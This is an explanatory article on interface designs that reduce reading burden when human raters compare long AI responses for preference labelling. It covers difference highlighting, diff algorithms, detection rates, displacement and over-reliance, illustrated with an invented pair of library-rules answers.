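# Interface designs that reduce reading burden when people compare long AI responses

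## The task of comparing two long responses

In a preference comparison, a person called the rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The responses usually come from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers collect many of these judgements, some to train models and some to find out which model people prefer. The task is often easy when the answers are short. But raters now also compare full research reports with sections and citations, and some models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer and can be longer than the answer itself. Raters often cannot or do not read two such texts closely.

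Designers have tried four kinds of interface to help raters compare long responses. The first highlights the differences between the two responses. The second splits a response into segments, which are continuous pieces of the original text such as a clause, a sentence or a section. The third breaks a response into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, usually rewritten from longer sentences by a language model. The fourth collapses the reasoning trace so that raters open only the parts that seem to matter. All four reduce the amount of reading, but it is less clear whether they help raters catch more errors or only change where raters take shortcuts.

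### What the labels are for

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats preference data as a stand-in for a formula that nobody can write down, one that would define what people want from a model. People can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first collect labels recording which response in each pair a rater chose. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those labels by giving the chosen response the higher score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score better.

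Some methods use preference labels to train a language model more directly than others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) discusses alongside RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct method. Raters chose between pairs of research reports, and their choices were used to train a model that writes a marking scheme for each new question. Another model marks new reports against that scheme, and the marks serve as the reward in training.

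People also make the same kind of judgement to evaluate models. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert raters compared 150 pairs of responses without knowing which response came from the model before training and which came from it afterwards. The best-known public example is Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Those votes produce the site's leaderboards, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also passes some of the feedback to model developers, so a vote can help train future models as well as rank current ones.

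A ranking needs a way to turn many separate choices into one number per model. CH-Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard one for this purpose, in which the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their ratings R:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

Equal ratings give a probability of one half, and a lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Fitting finds the ratings that make the recorded wins most likely, counting a tie as half a win.

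The label records very little of what the rater noticed, and it doesn't show whether the rater skimmed the responses or read every line. Some early RLHF projects let raters choose among eight degrees of preference, but Lambert points out that reward model training still reduced each rating to one of two values. He also stresses that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

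Many teams get preference labels from AI models instead of human raters because human labels are expensive to collect. Lambert writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

### What the screen shows

The usual screen has the prompt at the top, the two responses side by side beneath it, and a question at the bottom. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomized the left–right order of the answers and hid vote counts, timestamps and authors' names, so that raters saw only the text. Raters scrolled inside each panel to read answers that were too long to fit. The text boxes in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also scrolled. Scrolling panels show only part of a long response at a time, so raters may have to line up two passages on the same point by hand to see them together.

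Some raters have only a spreadsheet to work in. The instructions for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describe one with a comparison in each row and the raw text's formatting marks left in. Spreadsheets cut off long cells, so the instructions tell raters to expand them as needed. Each rater had 450 comparisons to do.

Other interfaces also give raters reference material. Raters for *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) saw reference notes from a search and a model's analysis of what the user wanted. They scored each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the candidates. CH-Wang and colleagues showed raters the source document on which both responses drew and told them to skim it first. Without a reference text, a rater can see that two responses conflict but has only memory and general knowledge to decide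 which is right.

The choices at the bottom of the screen also vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and allowed optional notes. Arena, then called LMArena, let voters declare a tie or reject both answers. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to use the tie option very rarely. Lv and colleagues removed it because ties in their pilot studies had piled up on the borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data. Lambert calls designing these interfaces more an art than a science, since researchers have not studied well how small changes to the screen affect users.

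### The library example

An invented pair of responses helps show what each design can and cannot do. A new member of a public library asks a chatbot how loans, renewals and late fees work. Under the library's rules, loans last 28 days and members may renew a loan twice, unless another reader has reserved the book. The late fee is 50p a day, up to £10. The rules do not cover DVDs. Responses A and B are both long and fluent, and together they have five faults.

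| Fault | Response A | Response B | The library's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differing error | Loans last 21 days | Loans last 28 days | 28 days |
| The shared error | Unlimited renewals | Unlimited renewals | Two renewals |
| The omission | No renewal of reserved books | No mention of reserved books | No renewal of reserved books |
| The contradiction | A limit of £10, but later a fee of £12 for 24 days | A limit of £10 | 50p a day, up to £10 |
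| The guess | DVD loans last 7 days | No mention of DVDs | Nothing on DVDs |

Response A gets £12 by charging 50p a day for 24 days. The multiplication is correct, but the charge for a late book stops at £10, which it reaches after 20 days. A's final answer also gives the 7 days for DVDs as fact, and only its reasoning trace shows that the figure is a guess.

Each fault takes a different kind of reading to find. A rater who compares A with B will notice that 21 and 28 conflict, but needs the rules to know which is right. Comparison also reveals the rule that B omits, which a rater reading only B would miss. Comparison does not reveal the shared error, because both responses make it. A rater can catch the contradiction by reading A alone, if they still remember the £10 limit when they reach the £12. They can find the guess by reading the reasoning trace, or by checking the rules and seeing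 no mention of DVDs.

B is more accurate, with two faults to A's four. Someone reading quickly might still prefer A, because it covers reserved books and DVDs and so looks more complete. The error they share, that renewals are unlimited, should not affect the choice because it counts equally against both. It does affect what a model learns from the choice, since the preferred response will contain the error either way.

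### The rater's five steps

Comparing two long responses involves five steps: understanding the prompt, reading both responses, finding the parts that correspond, judging each difference, and combining the judgements. This breakdown adapts one in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an interface that shows responses as lists of claims.

Raters need to understand the prompt first because the better response is the one that better answers that request. Lv and colleagues had their raters write down what the question called for, including its sub-questions, scope and intended audience, before they opened either report. In the library example, a rater who has noted "renewals" has a reason to look for the rule on reserved books and may notice that B leaves it out.

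The second step is to read each response from start to finish. Lv and colleagues asked people to read one report in full and then the other, without comparing them on the first pass.

Next the rater works out which part of A deals with the same point as which part of B. Two models seldom put their points in the same order, so the rater has to go back and forth. Shi and colleagues write the responses as sequences of n and m sentences. The rater reads n + m sentences, but there are n × m possible pairs. Two responses of 40 sentences each give 80 sentences to read and 1,600 pairs that might correspond. The rater can rule out nearly all of these using headings and common sense, but doing so still takes effort. Some sentences, such as A's rule on reserved books, have no match in the other response. A rater looking for matches between the responses can also miss the contradiction, because both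 conflicting statements are in A.

Judging a difference is a separate task from finding it. Shi and colleagues write the rater's judgment as a preference p(tᵢᵃ, tⱼᵇ | Q) between sentence i of response A and sentence j of response B, given the prompt Q. A rater may notice within seconds that one response has 21 where the other has 28, but not know which is right. Other differences are matters of taste, such as whether a worked example of a late fee helps the reader or pads the answer.

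In the last step, the rater combines these small preferences into one overall choice, Pref(A, B | Q). CH-Wang and colleagues observe that one response is rarely better throughout, so the rater has to decide whether a wrong loan period matters more than a missing rule. Most instructions don't say how to weigh such differences. Lv and colleagues deliberately set no fixed weights because they wanted to learn from the data how people trade one quality against another. They gave only an order of priority for cases where different qualities favored different reports: first whether the report answers the question, then usefulness, completeness and coherence.

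### Reading burden and the four designs

Reading burden is the time, memory and attention that a rater needs to read both responses and find where they differ. Lv and colleagues encouraged raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and allowed at most 30 pairs a day, or five to seven and a half hours of work at the limit. Shi and colleagues note that people may not read carefully, may forget what they have read, and may fail to compare all of it in their heads. Comparison is also harder when the responses are similar in quality. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so their raters had to look for small differences between two good texts.

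Satisficing means giving an answer that seems good enough without doing all the work the task requires. *Cascading Biases* (2022) traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon. According to *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), survey respondents satisfice when they skip or shorten the work of understanding a question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement or selecting a response.

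In a preference comparison, satisficing might mean reading the opening of each library response, noticing that A covers more ground, and choosing A. Lv and colleagues describe deciding after the first few paragraphs as a common failure, and they flagged any pair that a rater finished in under three minutes. That threshold catches the most hurried raters, but not one who spends ten minutes reading only the first half of each report.

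The four designs affect different steps. Highlighting the differences automates much of step three, because the software finds them and marks them in colour. A related kind of highlighting marks suspected errors, which also affects step four. Splitting the text into segments changes step two, because the rater reads and judges a short piece at a time. It also helps with step three if the interface lines up the segments of A with those of B. Atomic claims change steps two, three and four, because the rater reads lists instead of paragraphs, follows links between similar claims, and weighs one fact against another. Folding a reasoning trace changes step two by reducing how much text the rater reads.

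Raters using any of these designs must still understand the prompt and make the final choice. The designs also steer attention towards some parts of the text and away from others. This creates a risk of displacement, in which raters who follow the marks miss more of the unmarked errors.

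## How to tell better error detection from cutting corners elsewhere

Researchers can detect displacement only if they count marked and unmarked errors separately. Marked errors are those the interface highlights, for example with colour. Unmarked errors are those it leaves plain, dims or hides, such as a mistake inside a collapsed reasoning trace.

The detection rate is the share of real errors that raters notice, and a false alarm is correct text that a rater calls wrong. If an interface that marks possible errors leads raters to check the unmarked text less carefully (displacement), they will notice a smaller share of the unmarked errors than raters who see the same responses on a plain interface.

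### The detection formula

The overall detection rate, D, is a weighted average of the rates for marked and unmarked errors:

D = m × d_m + (1 − m) × d_u

Here m is the share of errors that the interface marks, d_m is the detection rate for marked errors, and d_u is the rate for unmarked errors. The design helps overall if D is higher than d_0, the detection rate on the plain interface.

Suppose raters catch half of all errors on the plain interface, so d_0 = 0.5. With the new design they catch 80 per cent of marked errors and 30 per cent of unmarked ones, so d_m = 0.8 and d_u = 0.3. Whether they catch more errors overall with the new design depends on what share of the errors it marks.

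| Share of errors marked (m) | Overall detection (D) | Compared with the plain interface (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | Worse |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | The same |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | Better |

The break-even share is (d_0 − d_u) / (d_m − d_u), which here is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.

A design can raise overall detection and still cause displacement. For example, if it marks 70 of 100 errors, raters might catch 56 of the marked errors, up from 35 without marks, but only 9 of the 30 unmarked errors, down from 15. The total rises from 50 to 65, but raters miss six more unmarked errors. Those six may matter more than the gain, and the formula wouldn't show this because it gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

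This example assumes that marked and unmarked errors are equally hard to find. In practice, a tool often misses the errors that people also find difficult, so a fair test compares how well people find the same errors with and without the marks. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports such a comparison for breast X-rays. Twenty professional readers saw 60 cases, 30 of which contained cancer, with a computer's prompts, and 19 other readers saw the same cases without them.

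| Cancers | Caught with prompts | Caught without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No prompt (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The evidence of displacement is that readers without the tool caught 46 per cent of the unprompted cancers, while readers with it caught only 21 per cent. Readers with the tool caught 81 per cent of the prompted cancers. The prompts don't explain the whole gap between 81 and 21 per cent, because the unprompted cancers were harder to detect even without the tool.

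The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They also concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without those six, the overall gap narrowed to 61 against 73 per cent but remained statistically significant.

The cases were also deliberately unusual, in that the tool had failed to mark two thirds of the cancers. In an earlier trial, it had missed only about 30 per cent, and its marks had no significant effect on how many cancers readers caught. An unchanged average can mean that marks have no effect, or that gains on marked errors cancel out losses on unmarked ones.

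### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without the tool. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these behaviours, and distinguishes them from trust. People may have to use a tool they distrust, and those who trust a tool may never check whether it is right.

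In most of these experiments, people answer alone, see the tool's advice, and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports both rates for teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. The second rate rose above 10 per cent when two AI assistants gave the same wrong answer.

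If researchers don't record people's answers before showing them the tool's, they can count only how often people agree with the tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this count mixes real reliance with cases where people would have reached the same answer alone. But asking for a first answer can change how carefully people look. In Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed fewer targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks than when both appeared together. If raters will use an interface from the start, it is therefore safer to compare them with a separate group using the plain interface.

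Displacement can happen even when a tool makes no mistakes. In the library example, software that highlights differences correctly marks 21 days against 28 but leaves the renewals error unmarked because both responses contain it. A rater who follows those marks and misses the renewals error has not accepted a false statement from the tool. If the software were presented as marking every error, treating the unmarked text as correct would be over-reliance as well as displacement.

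### Measures that can mislead

Agreement between raters is a common check on label quality, but raters who take the same shortcut will also agree. If everyone reads only the highlighted lines, they may all choose the same response and miss the same error. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotations by theme and showed some of these people suggestions from a language model. The suggestions pulled people's labels towards the model's, so higher agreement among people who see suggestions may only show that they saw the same ones.

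Raters may work faster because they find the relevant passages sooner or because they read less. In *HoT* (2025), people checking AI answers took about 47 seconds per answer with highlights, about 15 seconds less than without them. They also tended to believe that highlighted answers were correct, which is a risk when the answer is wrong. Assistance doesn't always save time. Schroeder and colleagues' participants averaged 54 seconds per item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them on the same quotations, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

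Stated confidence can rise even when the work doesn't improve. The same participants reported more confidence and better understanding when they had suggestions, yet they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explanations made people more confident in wrong answers without giving them any new information.

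People may also like a tool that does not help them. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), participants corrected speech transcripts with and without highlights on likely errors. They reduced the error rate by 0.47 on average without highlights, and by 0.48 and 0.45 with two versions of highlighting. Still, 22 participants preferred one of the highlighted versions, while 16 preferred no highlights. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) compared two settings of a simulated spell-checker with 47 people. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they made fewer errors with.

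Comparing new labels with earlier crowd labels works only if the earlier labels are good. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes routine human labels that were usually right but often covered only about half of the cases they should have. A design that helped raters find the other half would look worse against those labels, because each additional correct label would count as a mistake. Crowd workers also mark errors that aren't there. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of passages that crowd workers had marked as errors and found that slightly over half contained none. The researchers suspect that workers marked a claim as wrong when they couldn't quickly find support for it in the long source texts.

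Labels that people make with a tool's help are a poor standard for judging that tool. When Schroeder and colleagues scored a language model against labels that people had made after seeing its suggestions, the model's score rose significantly.

### Why false alarms matter

A rater who calls everything wrong has a perfect detection rate. Researchers therefore need to know how often raters object to correct text, and signal detection theory gives a standard way to combine the two rates. It separates the ability to tell errors from correct text, written d′, from a general readiness to say "error":

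d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose raters on the plain interface catch 50 per cent of errors and object to 10 per cent of correct passages, which gives a d′ of about 1.28. A new design raises these rates to 65 per cent and 18.5 per cent. Because d′ is still about 1.28, raters have become more willing to object but no better at telling errors from correct passages. In a preference comparison, these extra objections can lead a rater to reject the better response over a mistake it does not contain.

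*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) measured d′ and response bias while untrained volunteers searched breast X-rays. Computer marks in the right place raised d′ and also made volunteers readier to report a target. Marks on images with no target produced more false alarms. Gadala and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which readers missed more possible cancers in unmarked areas as the number of false computer marks increased.

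### Planted errors and realistic test sets

Researchers can count detections and false alarms only if they know where the errors are, so they can plant errors themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, first alone and then with AI scores beside their own. The researchers had changed 26 of the AI scores by at least two points and used 80 correct AI scores to check for false alarms. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not say that they had planted errors.

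Planted errors can reveal gains in error detection that general quality scores miss. In *QE4PE* (2025), researchers inserted critical errors into machine translations, and people edited 16 to 20 per cent more of them with highlights than without. A total like this does not show whether people with highlights missed more of the errors that were not highlighted.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on AI answers drawn from databases. The checks stopped at least 70 per cent of every kind of planted error but only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers the model itself produced. The kind of error also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran several AI reviewing systems on them. Seven errors went undetected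 by every system, and all seven were omissions. Neither test involved human raters, but together they suggest that researchers should plant omissions as well as false statements, and report detection rates for real errors alongside those for planted ones.

Kunar notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely, so a test full of errors can make raters look more alert than they would be at work. A remedy can also work differently when errors are rare. Kunar and Watson gave some volunteers a strong warning that the computer's marks were often wrong. On images with wrong marks, the warning reduced both misses and false alarms when half of all images contained a target, but only false alarms when one in ten did.

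Too many faulty items can also teach people to distrust the tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21 as the failure rate rose.

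These effects limit how far a result from one test set applies to another. If d_m and d_u are taken from an experiment and used in the formula with a different value of m, the result may be wrong, because raters who see a tool miss many errors may start to read the unmarked text more closely, which would change d_u as well. The shares of errors and of missed errors in the test should therefore be close to those that raters will meet in practice.

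Accuracy scores can mislead even when the share of errors is realistic. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90 per cent. Their measure gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, which removes the advantage of accepting everything.

### An experiment that would separate the two outcomes

The experiment needs pairs of long responses that experts have already checked, with errors planted in both marked and unmarked text. Researchers would randomly assign raters to the new design or a plain interface. Each error would be marked for some raters using the new design and unmarked for others. For a tool that highlights differences, researchers could plant an error in one response for some raters and in both responses for others. The plain-interface group would also get both versions. Researchers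 would also mark some correct passages, about as often as the real tool does.

Each rater would list the errors they found before choosing a response, because a rater can pick the better response without noticing any errors in the other. Researchers would then compare these lists with those from the plain-interface group, checking how often raters found each error and how many false alarms they raised.

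| Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | False alarms | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | As many | No more | Better detection |
| More | Fewer, but the total rises | No more | Better detection overall, with displacement |
| More | Fewer, and the total falls | No more | Displacement outweighs the gain |
| More | More | More | Raters may only be readier to object, so compare d′ |

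The experiment also needs enough unmarked errors. Researchers need roughly 90 independent judgements of unmarked errors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the tool marks 70 per cent of errors, they need about 300 judgements of planted errors per group, and more if each rater contributes several.

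## Highlighting the differences between two responses

Difference highlighting marks the words, phrases or sentences that appear in only one of two responses. Some tools instead mark the text that the responses share.

A difference highlight means only that the responses differ at that point. In the library example, the software would colour both A's 21 days and B's 28 days, even though 28 is correct. Highlighting suspected errors is a separate design, because the software has to judge whether the text is right. Difference highlighting needs only the two responses, so it takes little computation, but it doesn't help the rater decide which response to believe.

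### Comparing word by word

The oldest method is the diff, which programmers use to compare two versions of a file. A word-level diff looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The software then marks every word that isn't on that list.

Suppose A has "Loans last 21 days" and B has "Most loans last 28 days". The software fills in a grid in which L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of A's first i words and B's first j words. L is 0 when either text has no words yet. The other cells follow two rules:

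- If word i of A matches word j of B, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If they don't match, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

The last cell, L(4, 5), is 3. Tracing back through the grid from that cell gives the three shared words, "loans", "last" and "days", and the alignment below.

| Response A | – | loans | last | 21 | – | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response B | most | loans | last | – | 28 | days |
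| Marked? | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The rater sees three marked words out of nine, and two of them are the figures that conflict.

Highlighting differences works well when one text is a revision of the other. For *Metag* (2026), annotators linked reviewers' comments on research papers to the changes made in response. They saw the old and new versions side by side, with deletions in red, additions in green and moved text in blue. The diff algorithm in Git, a program for tracking changes to files, found the differences. Moved text needs its own colour because a plain diff treats a moved paragraph as one deletion and one addition.

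Comparison is also easier when the texts are all rewrites of the same original. *LENS* (2022) describes a screen for raters who compare more than 20 simplified versions of one text. A word-alignment model finds what each version changed, and the screen marks deletions with a red caret, paraphrases in bold and split sentences with two vertical bars. Raters correct any edits the model has miscategorized, which adds work but also gives them a reason to check the marks.

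### Why a word-level diff marks nearly everything

Responses that two models write separately have no common original and rarely use the same wording. If one response has "Loans last 21 days" and the other has "You can keep a book for 28 days", the only word they share is "days". A diff then marks 10 of the 12 words, and "21" and "28" get the same colour as "loans" and "keep".

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) compares responses from two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, to a question about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. The responses shared 65 distinct words, or 22.8 per cent of the total, while 121 appeared only in Gemini's and 99 only in GPT-4o's. A word-level diff would mark every use of the 220 unshared words, plus any shared words that came in a different order. Much of the unmarked text would be common words such as "the", which are little help in judging whether two passages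 make the same point.

Using the same model twice does not solve the problem, since five answers from Gemini to the Calvino prompt had an average word overlap of 42.4 per cent. The amount of marked text also varies between pairs. In another run of the prompt with both models, Berry counted only 52 words unique to one response and 49 unique to the other.

### Matching phrases, sentences and meanings

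*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents several alternatives to the diff for people reading dozens of responses at once. Its exact-match feature finds the longest run of words shared by each pair of responses. It splits runs that cross a sentence boundary, drops those shorter than three words, and ranks the rest by length and by how many responses contain them. It then colours the highest-ranked runs, limited to 12 or half the number of responses, whichever is smaller. A rater comparing two responses would therefore see only one highlighted phrase.

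Another feature highlights the five most distinctive words in each response. It ranks words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that one response uses often and the others seldom use. The textbook version multiplies a word's frequency in one response by log(N / n), where N is the number of responses and n is the number that contain the word. With only two responses, every shared word scores zero and every unique word gets the same multiplier, so the feature would pick the words that one response repeats most and the other never uses. A wrong figure that appears once, such as A's 21, could easily miss the top five. Gero and colleagues saw a related problem with small sets of short responses, where the feature often picked less meaningful words.

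Their own method, positional diction clustering, groups sentences that have similar wording and come at similar points in their responses. For two sentences X and Y, the wording score is:

similarity = (words of X found in Y + words of Y found in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

The software multiplies this score by 1.5, adds a score for similarity of position, and considers grouping the sentences if the total is above 1.2. "Loans last 21 days" and "Loans last 28 days" have a wording score of 6/8, or 0.75. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.125, so they can form a group unless they are at almost opposite ends of the responses. "You can keep a book for 28 days" has a wording score of only 2/12 against "Loans last 21 days". If position scores run from 0 to 1, this pair would need a position score above 0.95.

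At least 70 per cent of the sentences in a merged group must also come from different responses. With only two responses, this limits each group to one sentence from each, so the software could not match one sentence in response A with two sentences in response B that make the same point.

The groups can appear as matching colours in the full responses, or as lists with similar sentences on consecutive lines. In the lists, a word is grey if the same word is in the same place on the line above. If "Loans last 28 days" came directly under "Loans last 21 days", only "28" would stay black.

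Software can use embeddings to match sentences that have similar meanings but share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The software can link each sentence in response A to the sentence in response B with the closest embedding, and treat it as unmatched if even the closest one is beyond a set cut-off. If the cut-off is too loose, the software links unrelated sentences, and if it is too strict, a reworded sentence looks like an omission.

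Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, applied the same idea to single words. They scored how far each word in A differed from everything in B:

diff(aᵢ) = 1 − max over j of cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ))

Here h is the embedding of a word in its context, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A word with a close counterpart anywhere in B scores near 0, so the order of the sentences matters much less than in a diff. The scores correlated with human labels at 0.64 on pairs of single sentences, and at 0.57 on five-sentence texts that also included paraphrases and had the sentences of one text partly reordered. The model was small by current standards, and the longer texts were unrelated sentences joined together. A newer test set, *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), uses real documents. People compared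 English texts with their counterparts in other languages and clicked on the words that made up each difference.

Some differences are hard even for a person to mark. Vamvas and Sennrich give the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The meaning has reversed, but it is unclear which words should be highlighted.

Embeddings are probably better at pairing sentences than at showing how they differ. Two sentences about loan periods are likely to have similar embeddings even if one gives the figure as 21 and the other as 28. A tool could therefore use embeddings to place the two sentences side by side, then either run a word-level diff on them or leave the rater to compare them.

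Rough alignments can also distract readers. In a study for *Pearmut* (2026), ten bilingual people rated 540 translations on two screens, one of which showed approximately which characters in the two texts corresponded. Some raters found this distracting and liked being able to turn it off.

### Three tools and how researchers tested them

Gero and colleagues tested their features on 24 graduate students, who also did similar tasks with a plain list of responses. In one task, students chose the best of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The features had no significant effect on how long students took or how willing they were to send the result, perhaps because nine short emails are few enough to read in full.

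In the other task, students had ten minutes to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, each meant to be under 100 words. They listed significantly more differences with the features than without them. They also worked longer with the features (9.7 minutes versus 8.8), and students who spent more time tended to list more differences. The researchers counted the differences but did not score whether each one was correct. The students were also describing how two models tend to write, rather than deciding which of two responses was better.

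Eight case studies, in which people brought their own work, showed the features' limits. Exact matches were mostly stock phrases, such as "However, it is important to note". Sentence grouping highlighted nothing in one writer's set of stories and poems because they varied too much. A participant working on trademark law found it useful to compare adjectives across similar sentences, but she needed the surrounding text to understand them.

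*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for comparing pairs of responses, which shows overlapping words in green. It is mainly meant to help developers understand ratings that an AI judge has already given. The researchers watched six Google employees use it on their own evaluations for about 45 minutes each. One employee hid the AI judge's scores and tried to predict them from the responses, which is close to what a preference rater does. The researchers observed how people worked but did not measure whether the green text made their judgements more accurate. In a longer paper on the tool, Kahng and colleagues report that it had more than 1,000 users in its first five months, which is evidence of demand but not of better ratings.

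LLMbench is for humanities scholars who want to read two responses closely. It highlights every word that appears in only one response and scrolls both panels together to keep matching passages level. Berry demonstrates it on a prompt about a Calvino essay and reports no user study. His example also shows that scrolling the panels together may not keep matching passages level. By the 26th token (a word or part of a word), Gemini was describing the essay's themes, while GPT-4o was still explaining when and where Calvino gave it as a lecture.

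### Whether raters can ignore what the responses share

The case for ignoring shared text is that it cannot affect which response is better. Suppose a response's worth is the sum of the worth of its parts. Let S be the worth of everything the two responses share, and let U_A and U_B be the worth of what is unique to each. Then:

V(A) − V(B) = (S + U_A) − (S + U_B) = U_A − U_B

Text that appears in both responses adds the same amount to each rating, so it doesn't affect which response the rater prefers, whether it is excellent or full of mistakes. If two 40-sentence responses share 25 sentences, the rater can read only the other 15 in each, or 30 sentences instead of 80, and make the same choice. Skipping the shared text also loses nothing when the choices are used to train a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two ratings.

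The argument fails when the worth of a unique part depends on the shared text. A's contradiction is an example. Both responses give the £10 limit, so that limit is shared text, while the £12 fee for 24 days appears only in A. A rater who reads only the differences can check that 24 times 50p is £12 and find nothing wrong. An extra sentence can also look useful on its own and turn out to repeat a point that both responses have already made. The formula then needs a term for how the parts fit together:

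V(A) − V(B) = U_A − U_B + I(S, U_A) − I(S, U_B)

I(S, U_A) is the value A gains or loses from how well its unique text, U_A, fits with the shared text, S. This value is negative for the £12 fee, and a rater has to read S to estimate it.

Cancellation also doesn't help when raters have to judge each response on its own. Some projects ask raters to score each response's accuracy separately, and some let them say that both responses are bad. An error in the shared text S lowers both accuracy scores and may justify rejecting both responses, so a rater who skips S will get these labels wrong even if they choose correctly between A and B.

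The argument also depends on the software correctly identifying what the responses share. LLMbench would mark nothing in the two sentences about flights, because they contain the same words. A rater who took the unmarked sentences as equivalent would miss that they have opposite meanings.

People do skip text they think they have already read. One student in Gero and colleagues' study stopped finishing highlighted sentences that looked similar to earlier ones. This is a sensible way to get through 50 short pieces of advice, but in a preference comparison it could cause displacement.

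### Difference highlighting on the library example

The table below assumes an ideal tool, which pairs sentences by meaning and marks only real differences between the two final answers.

| Fault | What the tool marks | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The differing error | 21 days in A, 28 days in B | Find out which figure is right |
| The shared error | Nothing | Notice the mistake in unmarked text |
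| The omission | A's sentence on reserved books | Recognise that B needs this rule |
| The contradiction | The £12 fee in A | Connect it with the unmarked £10 limit |
| The guess | The 7-day DVD loan in A | Check the rules or the reasoning trace |

Highlighting helps most with the error that differs between the responses. The rater sees the two figures at once and can look up the loan period without first reading both responses to find the conflict. The omission in B is also easier to find, although the highlight appears in A because B has no text to mark.

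The marks could also make A look even more complete than it does without them. Two of the three passages that appear only in A, the £12 fee and the DVD loan period, are faults.

The clearest risk is an error that both responses share, because a tool that correctly marks differences leaves it unmarked. A tool that colours overlapping words would highlight the error as a point of agreement, which raters might take as a sign that the claim is true. A word-level diff could draw attention to the error by accident. If A wrongly says "renew as often as you like" and B wrongly says "no limit on renewals", the diff marks both phrases as differences, which gives the rater a reason to look at them. A tool that is better at matching meaning would not mark them, so it could make the error harder to find.

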